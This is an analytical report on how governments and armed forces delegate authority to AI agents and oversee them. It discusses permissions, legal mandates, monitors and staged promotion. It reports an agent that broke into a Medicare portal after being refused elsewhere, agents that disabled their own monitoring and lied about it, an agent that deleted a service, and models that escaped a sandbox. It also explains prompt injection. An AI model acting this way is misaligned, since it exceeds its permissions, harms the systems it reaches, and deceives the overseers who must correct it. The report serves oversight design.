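Each of the three limits prevents a different problem. The user's limit stops people from using an agent to see information they could not see themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. The agent's limit keeps a letter-writing program from closing claims, even for a supervisor who could close them herself. The task's limit protects the other 399 files if the agent misunderstands the request.

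Agents can also hand work to other agents, but an agent may not pass on more permission than it has. Otherwise, an agent limited to one claim file could get around that limit by creating a helper with access to all 60,000. The second agent may also need less permission than the first. For example, if the letter-writing agent asks another agent to translate the draft into Vietnamese, the translating agent doesn't need to open the claim file.

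The rule needs adjusting in some cases. An agent that reorders spare parts overnight has no user present, so it should do only what both its own limits and the task's limits allow, and a named official should be responsible for the task. Sometimes an agent also has to do something its user can't. For example, a claimant may want to know when her next payment is due but have no access to the payment database. The agency should give her the right to make that one request about her own claim, and the agent can pass the request on.

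The hardest part of delegating authority to an agent is defining the limits of the task. "Draft a letter on this file" is easy to turn into permissions, but "sort out this claimant's problem" is not. If the limits are too tight, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more access, and staff may start to approve every request without reading it. Agencies should mostly begin with tasks narrow enough to describe in advance.

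### When a program obeys the wrong text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. For example, a claimant might upload a document that includes a sentence telling the AI agent to approve the claim. The agent was only supposed to summarise the document, but it may treat the sentence as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. If the agent has the authority to approve claims, it might approve this one, even though the claimant has no such authority.

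Delegating authority to an AI agent can create a new version of the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking every action.

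In another scenario, a user asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which record traffic in and out of the network, because its own permissions allow it to, even though the user is not in the privileged IT group. The overlap rule would have stopped this because it also limits the agent to what the user is allowed to do, and this user had no right to delete the logs.

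In the letter-writing example, the rule stops a planted sentence from making the agent approve a claim or open another file. The sentence could still trick the agent into putting something false or private in the draft, so the caseworker has to read the letter before she sends it.

### Where law and computing come apart

Even a perfect set of permissions wouldn't make an agent's acts lawful. In Pintarich's case, legal power and technical ability did not match. Celantano had the legal power to cancel the interest but thought he did not. The letter system was technically able to make an offer in the Deputy Commissioner's name, although nobody had decided to make one.

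| | In law | In computing |
|---|---|---|
| What someone passes on | The right to decide | The ability to act |
| Who sets the limit | The legislature or an office-holder | Whoever administers the system |
| An act beyond the limit | A court may set it aside later | The software blocks it, or it happens |
| Passing it on again | Forbidden without permission | Possible wherever the software allows it |
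| Withdrawing it | People who have not heard may still rely on it | Works once every system rejects the old credential |

Suppose a statute lets only senior officers stop a benefit payment, but an administrator gives a junior team's agent access to the payment system. The agent can then stop a payment unlawfully and still pass every check, because the software only compares the request with a list of permissions, and nobody compared that list with the statute. An agency can reduce this risk by having a lawyer record, for each permission that affects people's rights, which official holds the power to take that action and whether that official may delegate it.

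Blycha and colleagues point out that cancelling an agent's authority does not immediately free the organisation from the agent's promises. A supplier who has dealt with the agent for months, and does not know its authority has been cancelled, may still be able to enforce an order the agent places the next day.

### The joint guidance on AI agents

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote the guidance that describes the calendar bot. The two US agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) the next day.

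Their central advice is that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest looking for simpler solutions first, such as abolishing a pointless process instead of automating it. For organisations that go ahead, the detailed advice includes these controls:

- **Identity:** every agent should have its own cryptographic keys and appear in a register, and systems should refuse any agent that does not.
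- **Permissions:** the agent should get access only for the current sub-task and lose it afterwards, and the system should check each request afresh.
- **Delegation:** agents may not change their own privileges. Any handover needs approval, or else an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.
- **Approval:** designers or operators decide which acts need a person's consent, and the agent never does.
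- **Logs:** agents should have no means of altering them, and a person must approve any request to delete them.

The rule on approval is particularly important because an agent that can classify its own acts as low-risk can avoid human approval without breaking any rule. The controls work best together, because a record of who granted what authority is useless if the agent can edit it.

In their guidance, the agencies suggest that several agents should have to agree before a moderately risky act, and that a person should also have to agree to the riskiest ones. But agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised their own output and rated it more highly than that of other models. The agencies also give no figures for how much each control reduces the risk, and their scenarios are invented, although real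 cases exist. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list without its user's approval.

The limit to low-risk tasks is stricter than much of the rest of the guidance, which explains how to approve high-impact actions. Read literally, it would rule out the letter-writing agent, since a benefits file is sensitive. It fits even less well with the Pentagon's plans. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, endorsed the guidance less than four months after Hegseth's AI strategy called for agents that help manage battles, up to and including strikes. The guidance is only advice, so it doesn't override the strategy, but a commander who wants to give an agent a role in targeting would struggle to explain why the department's own security experts were wrong.

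### NIST's work on agent identity

Engineers need more detail than this to build a system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's technical guidance, began work on the identity of agents in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible project and invited public comments until 2 April.

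The draft is mostly a list of problems that nobody has fully solved. For instance, Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are hard to predict, how the agent can prove it has authority for a particular act, and how to handle an agent acting on behalf of someone else. They also ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's, so that a log can show who approved what. Another open problem is how to stop an agent from piecing together a secret from files its user is allowed to open, since the overlap rule checks each file separately.

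Booth and colleagues would start from existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth can carry the kind of token the caseworker's agent needs, but someone still has to decide what the token should allow. They plan to produce a practice guide with a working example, which NIST would build in its laboratory from commercial products.

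The first stage would cover only agents inside an organisation, which controls both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. Governments will need a way to handle those too, because a claimant may soon send her own AI agent to argue with the benefits agency, which will have to verify that she sent it.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference listing for a 10 November talk on the next steps. The project was still being planned at that point. Agencies that deploy agents in the meantime have to write their own rules. ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* reports that the industry group CoSAI recommends keeping an agent's own permissions separate from those it uses on someone's behalf, and checking authorisation at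 every step.

### Legal limits that software can check

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a way to combine the legal and technical parts of delegation. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each AI agent would appear in an independent public register, linked to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. That party would sign a mandate setting out what the agent may do. The mandate would be a legal document in ordinary language, and clauses that work as clear rules would also have a version in code.

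A separate program, called the legal interlock, checks each act against the mandate before it takes effect. The interlock sits outside the AI model, so a clever argument that persuades the model does not change the rules. It can give four verdicts. Suppose a benefits agency lets an agent pay arrears of up to $200:

| What the agent tries to do | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $150 that the agency owes | Allow | The amount is within the limit |
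| Change a claimant's bank details | Deny | The mandate forbids it |
| Pay $150 when two income records conflict | Escalate | The clauses do not settle the case |
| Request a record under an agreement with the tax office | Forward | The agreement names another system to decide |

When the interlock escalates an act, a responsible person receives an exact description of it and decides whether to approve it. If she approves, the interlock carries out that act and nothing else, so the agent can't get approval for a payment of $150 and then send $1,500. The log records her name and her decision. The designers also want software to learn from these decisions, but the software could only tighten the limits. A person would have to amend the mandate to widen the agent's authority.

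Escalation, like any human approval, becomes less reliable when too many requests wear the reviewer down. The mandate would therefore limit the number of escalations. Above that limit, the interlock would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. An agent also couldn't approve requests from agents it had created. These are good rules, but Blycha and colleagues accept that the rules can't guarantee how carefully a reviewer thinks.

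Under the narrowing rule, a new agent gets a credential that derives from its creator's and can't exceed it, so cancelling the creator's credential also cancels all those derived from it. For the armed forces, the mandate would name the Accountable Officer whom Australian defence policy already requires for each AI function. It could also require both a commander and a legal officer to approve certain attacks. If a drone lost contact with its base, its authority would end when it reached the edge of its approved area or its approved time ran out.

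Written limits work much better for duties that software can check. Software can check whether a payment exceeds $200, but it can't reliably check whether a refusal is fair or whether the likely civilian deaths from an attack are excessive. Blycha and colleagues leave the judgement about an attack to the commander and the legal officer. Anything the drafters forget also goes unchecked. An agent might stay within its $200 limit but pay the easy claims first and leave the most desperate people waiting, because nobody wrote a clause about the order of payment.

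The plan would also need new laws before a public register could bind people who never agreed to use it. Checking the code against the mandate is useful, but someone also has to check the mandate against the statute, because an agency could write a perfect mandate for a power it had no right to delegate.

There is no evidence yet that the full design works. Its designers are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare it with existing controls, but they had no results to report in November. They say it would prevent certain failures, but they describe these statements as design claims that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. An attacker who took control of the interlock, for example, might be able to forge or suppress its records.

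The closest test so far involved a different and simpler system. Blycha and colleagues describe how Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino of Flinders University built a layer of fixed rules around AI models that advise public servants. It made the models cite approved sources, and it refused high-risk questions or sent them to a person. The researchers tried it on four leading models, scoring about 12,600 answers under the rules of two Australian states, and all four models improved.

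This is encouraging evidence that rules outside a model can make its behaviour more consistent. But the test covered only single answers to single questions, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations. A bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent might make a dozen changes before anyone looks. A related study found that one such layer of rules made a model more vulnerable to planted instructions, because it presented every source on its approved list as authoritative. An extra check fixed the cases the researchers had found. Anyone who builds an interlock for agents should expect similar unforeseen flaws and test for them before letting it control real payments.

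## How oversight holds up when agents act on their own

Designs like these are not yet mature, but Pentagon staff already use large numbers of AI agents to draft reports, search military networks for intruders and prepare options for commanders. Officials have announced some oversight for each use, but most of it suits software with one fixed job, or people working at human speed.

### Agents that staff build themselves

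In spring 2026, the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool, to its GenAI.mil portal. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can carry out multi-step tasks and take in data from various sources, and users can share them with a team "for immediate deployment".

Official counts of these agents differ widely. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) quotes an official who put the total at over 103,000 by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool became available. In May, Stanley gave Congress a figure of over 60,000, which may have covered only agents in use. In June, Stanley's office reported "hundreds of thousands" (CDAO, 2026). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security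 agencies* gives a figure of more than half a million, but Google sponsored the page and has an interest in making its product look popular.

Many of these agents probably do very little. In April, staff started about 180,000 agent sessions a week, each being one use of one agent by one person. That averages fewer than two sessions a week for each of the 103,000 agents, and a few popular agents probably account for many of the sessions.

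The popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation will require. Others describe images or analyse financial data. The portal has security approval for unclassified work only. Users should review drafts before submitting them. Officials also told Breaking Defense that a test team evaluates the safety and reliability of work that involves AI.

These safeguards apply to the platform or rely on the user, and officials did not describe a separate review of each agent. At 30 minutes per agent, reviewing 103,000 agents would take one person 51,500 hours, or almost 29 years of work. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had three staff in February.

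Managers also want staff to use the tool. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that staff are "pressurized to use it" and that the department had lost some very good people, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Glassman described a short-staffed team that used the portal to write a report for Congress and called the result its best in five years. The report may well have been that good, but Congress uses such reports to oversee the department, so an invented figure that a tired reviewer missed would mislead lawmakers.

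### Agents on the Army's networks

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, has a more careful procedure. In April 2026, it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people who build and train agents. By August, 17 groups of agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

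The command treats an agent rather like a recruit. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* reports that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and that a person watches it on its first missions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that people still make every decision about risk. The US Army's *Forging the Future* reports that the command also has an AI Governance Board, which checks new tools for compliance.

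By October, the task force had planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that the agents practise in a sandbox, a closed test environment, before they work on the Army's own network. Eubank said that none of them "have strayed to this point". This is encouraging, but it is a commander's assessment of his own programme, and he gave no error rate.

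Another Army programme, Project Griffin, would give agents more freedom. The Army wants them to respond to attacks automatically, with measures that range from temporary firewall blocks to software patches. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the safeguards that suppliers must provide, including a complete audit trail, adjustable thresholds for how confident the system must be before it acts, a "master kill switch" and an "undo" function. More than 100 companies applied, and by October the Army had chosen two. The safeguards are sensible, but the companies still have to meet these requirements.

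### Agents that prepare targeting options

Agent Network, a flagship project in Hegseth's January strategy, uses AI agents for battle management. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. In it, the department promises rigorous testing and oversight but gives no schedule, error limit or plan to publish results.

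Leaving the final choice to commanders is an important limit, and it gives the agents a narrower role than the "kill chain execution" in the January strategy. But the agents still select which of thousands of reports get attention. Commanders can reject a bad option, but they may never learn about a good one that the agents left out.

In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and governing all of them would be nearly impossible. One anonymous official's view is weak evidence, but the number of agents on GenAI.mil makes it easy to believe.

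### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The public record of agents that misbehave comes mostly from the companies that build them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. METR notes that many of these documents give very little detail. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, most from May or June.

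One of these cases involved a government. OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to study medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

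| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other bodies have heard |
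| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the breach. It happened between 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, which was late morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so the time of day does not explain why the company missed it. OpenAI found the incident only when it looked back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took about four more weeks to email Services Australia, and used an inbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for about 35 hours.

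The harm appears to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information, though investigations were continuing. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and ordered an urgent review.

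Australia was the victim in this case and was not running the agent, so the case does not show how often a government's own agents break rules. An agent with the usual safeguards might have stopped at the first refusal. The 19 published cases are very few compared with billions of runs, but nobody can work out a rate from them because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and may have missed others. The company admits that there is no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

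The case is still relevant to government AI agents because the assignment was harmless. An agency's reviewers would probably have taken only minutes to approve a proposal to research medical spending.

### A use that changes after approval

Reviewers assume that an AI system will be used only as they approved. Staff can already drift into using a chat assistant for something new, and this can happen much faster with agents, which they can build and share in minutes. Suppose an accountant at a military base builds an agent that summarises invoices. A colleague copies it and adds an instruction to flag suspicious suppliers, and a third person has it email those suppliers for an explanation. Within a week, staff are using a tool built to summarise invoices to accuse companies of fraud, and nothing has prompted a review.

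Interviews with German officials suggest that many agencies would miss such a change. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Project teams consulted the data protection or security unit about specific events, such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature, and oversight mostly stopped once they had approval. Only one of the six officials mentioned a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

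Officials often described the relationship between project teams and these units as adversarial. The units could veto a project, and getting their approval often took several rounds of changes. Some teams therefore cut their plans down before showing them to anyone. The difficulty of getting approval may have removed some bad ideas, but it also gives teams a reason not to seek it. An agent that connects to new data every week would need approval so often that its owner might stop applying.

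Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents must do much of the daily oversight themselves, with some central control. This makes sense because those departments see what the agents do. But the interviewees also said that staff outside the digital units already have heavy workloads and few digital skills, and the plan would give them more work. Mixed teams, in which compliance specialists join the project from the start, seem more promising, since officials who had worked in them reported more successful projects.

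Schmitz and colleagues interviewed only six officials, too few to represent a whole country's administration. They found all six through a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so these officials probably know more about AI than most other officials. The interviews also dealt mainly with how agencies oversee existing digital projects, and the conclusions about AI agents are largely inferred from that.

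An agency can partly solve the problem by approving limits on what an agent can do, instead of approving its purpose. If the invoice agent has no permission to send anything, it can't email suppliers, whatever instructions a colleague adds.

Permissions have their own weakness. An agent that is refused access may look for another way to reach its goal. The health institute's controls blocked the agent, which then moved on to Medicare. Most people would stop after a refusal, if only because they fear punishment. An agency should therefore treat repeated refusals as a warning and pause the agent until someone has reviewed the case.

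### More acts than anyone can approve

Human approval works only if a person has time to consider each action. An agent that takes 500 actions an hour leaves a reviewer about seven seconds for each. The Army wants agents on its networks because its analysts can't keep up with automated attacks, so making an analyst approve every response would defeat the purpose.

One way around this is for an analyst to approve whole plans. An agent might propose to block 40 addresses for an hour and patch three servers, and the analyst would accept or reject all of it. This saves a lot of time, but the analyst has to foresee the combined effect of the actions. Three patches may each be harmless alone but together take a hospital's network offline.

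Plan approval also helps only if the agent has to ask for it. Breaking Defense recounts a case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an Amazon agent set out to upgrade a software service. It deleted the whole service to start again, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent did not need permission to delete the service.

The Army may also relax approval requirements in wartime. Breaking Defense reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested after a wargame that there might be "a different risk appetite" in conflict than in peacetime. Officials are considering a "risk continuum" policy, under which human involvement would vary with the circumstances, according to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*.

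Pugh is right that a network could fall while an analyst is still reading requests. But under this policy, people would check agents least when an enemy was trying hardest to deceive them. The Army should decide in peacetime what agents may do in a war and test them with that much freedom. A commander under attack would then at least know how the agents had performed without close supervision.

### Logs that do not explain the act

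An auditor can see from a log that an agent opened a file at 10:42 and sent a command a second later. To judge whether this was a mistake or a sensible response, the auditor also needs to know why the agent did it. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, which helps, but that reasoning is also text generated by the model and may not describe what caused the action.

An agent's report about its own work may also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

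Auditors should compare an agent's account with records it could not have written, such as the payment system's list of payments. They may also need records from the supplier, because an agency might have a list of everything an agent did but not the text of its reasoning, which is held by the company that runs the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that both developers and deploying organisations keep certain information and give it to investigators on request. A government can write that duty into its contracts, but it has to do so before an incident happens.

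### Acts that nobody chose

A forum that holds someone to account usually asks why they acted as they did, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided to break into a Medicare portal. Albanese sought advice on whether any offence had taken place, which may not be simple to answer because many crimes require intent.

Looking for the person who made the earlier decision is more useful, as it is with weapons that choose their own targets. Someone at OpenAI gave internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice what it did. The company can explain and change those choices even though nobody chose the break-in.

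Responsibility is harder to assign when agents pass from one user to another. Suppose a sergeant builds an agent to chase overdue equipment and shares it with 4,000 people. One of them uses it when the stock database is wrong, and the agent cancels a contractor's access to the base. The sergeant wrote the instructions, the user started the agent, an official approved the platform, and Google supplied the model. All four could reasonably say that they had not expected this. Eubank's rule that people are responsible for all the risk is a good one, but it needs a named person responsible for each agent.

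### A framework for military agents

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) sets out how armed forces could measure their control over agents during a mission. The framework addresses six ways a commander may lose control.

| What goes wrong | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an instruction | Before deployment, compare its interpretations with what officers meant |
| It accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Measure the change in its behaviour against the change the officer wanted |
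| It trusts its own evidence over the officer's | Make it report disagreements and obey an explicit override |
| Many small acts add up to something irreversible | Give it a budget for irreversible acts |
| The officer no longer knows what it is doing | Require regular updates, and allow only reversible acts if one is missed |
| One faulty agent sets off a chain reaction in a group | Isolate the agents that no longer respond properly |

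Each control produces a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest of the six becomes the overall Control Quality Score. Above 0.8, the agents continue as normal. Below 0.6, they may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2, they switch to a safe behaviour chosen in advance. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the agents can't avoid them by arguing.

Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones accept the data as true, and the overall score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders all the drones to ignore the target, but one moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 the score is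 back to 0.86.

The scenario's figures are not quite consistent. At minute 28, the drones' budget score is 0.71, so 29 per cent of the budget for irreversible acts is gone. The amount used can never fall, and the overall score can't be higher than the lowest of the six scores. The overall score could reach 0.86 only if the commander had granted a larger budget, and nothing in the scenario indicates that this happened.

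Sahoo also argues that the overall score captures the combined effect of several problems, but it can't, because it is only the lowest of the individual scores. At minute 28, the score for agreement with the commander is 0.58 and the score for obeying corrections is 0.67. If the drone had obeyed corrections perfectly, the overall score would still have been 0.58. An armed force that adopted this method would need another way to recognise that two failures together are worse than one.

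Nobody has tested the framework on real agents, and Sahoo accepts that the measures still need calibration, so the thresholds are best read as placeholders. Sahoo also accepts that officers may struggle to watch so many measures, and that an enemy could fake signs of trouble to make the drones restrict themselves.

The idea of measuring corrections is still valuable, and civilian agencies could try it now. Suppose staff tell an agent that handles 300 letters a day to move 60 of them to another queue. If it moves 57, it has made 95 per cent of the change they asked for. If it confirms the instruction but moves only 12, staff have found a serious problem while testing it on a harmless task. Sahoo suggests issuing such test corrections at intervals and making them look like ordinary instructions.

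### Owners, limits and off switches

The most basic remedy is a register that names an owner for each agent. Each entry should record what the agent is for, what it can change and when its approval expires. Expiry dates are especially useful in armed forces, where people move to new posts every few years and may leave working agents behind. An agency could also switch off any agent that nobody has used for 60 days, which would probably remove a large share of the agents on GenAI.mil. There would still be too many left to examine closely, so reviewers should concentrate on agents that can alter records or contact people outside the organisation.

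Limits on irreversible acts can prevent harm, whereas a register only shows investigators whom to call. Under Sahoo's budget, each act has a score, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for transmitting an order to release a weapon. When the total reaches the limit, the agent has to stop and ask for more budget. This works well for small acts that add up, but it is unsafe for grave ones. Each drone in the scenario has a budget of 5, which would let an armed agent transmit five orders to release weapons before it had to pause. The gravest acts need a person's approval every time, however much budget is left.

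Agencies also need a way to stop an agent, but most of the damage may happen before anyone uses it. Suppose a faulty agent changes 10 records a second. If staff notice after 10 minutes and the off switch takes five seconds, the agent will change 6,000 records before they notice and 50 more while it shuts down. Noticing the fault sooner would therefore help far more than making the switch faster. Staff must also have clear authority to use the switch without waiting for a manager, and should practise using it.

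The Army is right to ask for an undo function as well, since stopping an agent leaves its earlier changes in place. But undoing a change does not remove the effects it has already had. If an agent wrongly blocks a field hospital's connection for 20 minutes, doctors will still have gone without the messages they needed during that time, even after the block is removed.

### Automated monitors and gradual promotion

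People can't watch every agent, so other software will have to do much of the watching. Ax Sharma of the company Manifold Security told Coker that if a leading AI lab could not see its own agent misbehave in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. That seems right, but false alarms can easily overwhelm the people who check them.

Suppose the Pentagon monitors 180,000 agent sessions a week and 18 of them, or 1 in 10,000, involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these will find about 16. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sessions, it will also raise about 1,800 false alarms. Checking all the alerts at 15 minutes each would take more than 450 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 11 people. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, so the reviewers would soon expect every alert to be false.

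If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, reviewers would get about 196 alerts a week, of which one in 12 would be real. Two people could manage that. An agency should ask suppliers for a monitor's false alarm rate as well as the share of misconduct it catches. The monitor should also be able to pause an agent on its own when waiting for a reviewer would be dangerous, because pausing an agent by mistake usually does less harm than letting it make a wrong payment.

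Army Cyber Command's practice of giving agents freedom in stages is probably the best of these remedies, because it ties their authority to evidence that they are reliable. An agent works first in a sandbox, then on the real network with someone checking, and staff remove restrictions as it proves itself. But the sandbox has to be closed off from outside systems. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned organisations about an OpenAI test in which models that were supposed to be completing a benchmark got into Hugging Face, an outside platform for AI researchers.

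The stages also need numerical thresholds. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 acts, testers need to see about 30,000 acts without one. If they have seen only 300, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below 1 per cent. Staff should move an agent back to an earlier stage after a serious mistake, or after a change of model, since the old record then describes a different system. Eubank has explained how the command reduces its guardrails over time, but not what would make it restore them.

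### Could agents be easier to oversee than people?

People who favour using agents in government can argue that agents are easier to check than staff. Software can record every file an agent opens, every command it sends and every reply it receives. No agency could record its employees so closely, and most people would object if it tried. An auditor can only guess why a caseworker refused a claim, but can give an agent the same claim again with one fact changed and see whether the result changes.

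Agents also build a track record much faster than human staff. An agent that takes 500 actions an hour will reach the 30,000 needed for a strong safety claim in 60 hours. A caseworker who decides 20 claims a day would need 1,500 working days, or more than six years. When engineers find a fault in an agent, they can correct every copy the same afternoon, whereas retraining 5,000 caseworkers takes months and some will forget what they were taught. Human staff also lie, look up former partners in databases, and leave without documenting their work.

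This argument is strong for routine work with a clear right answer, such as checking whether a form is complete. It is weaker where agents can do unexpected things, because a rerun only repeats the situations that someone thought to test. An agent's mistakes can also spread much further. A careless caseworker might mishandle 20 claims in a day, but a faulty agent running as 1,000 copies could mishandle every claim in the country in a morning.

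The fuller record that agents leave is useful only if someone examines it in time. OpenAI had enough information to reconstruct what its agent did at the Medicare portal, but took almost eight weeks to find it. An employee who broke into a government system might have left a much poorer record, but would probably have known it was wrong, and a colleague might have noticed. Agencies that replace staff with agents lose that informal check, so they should spend part of the savings on people to read the logs.
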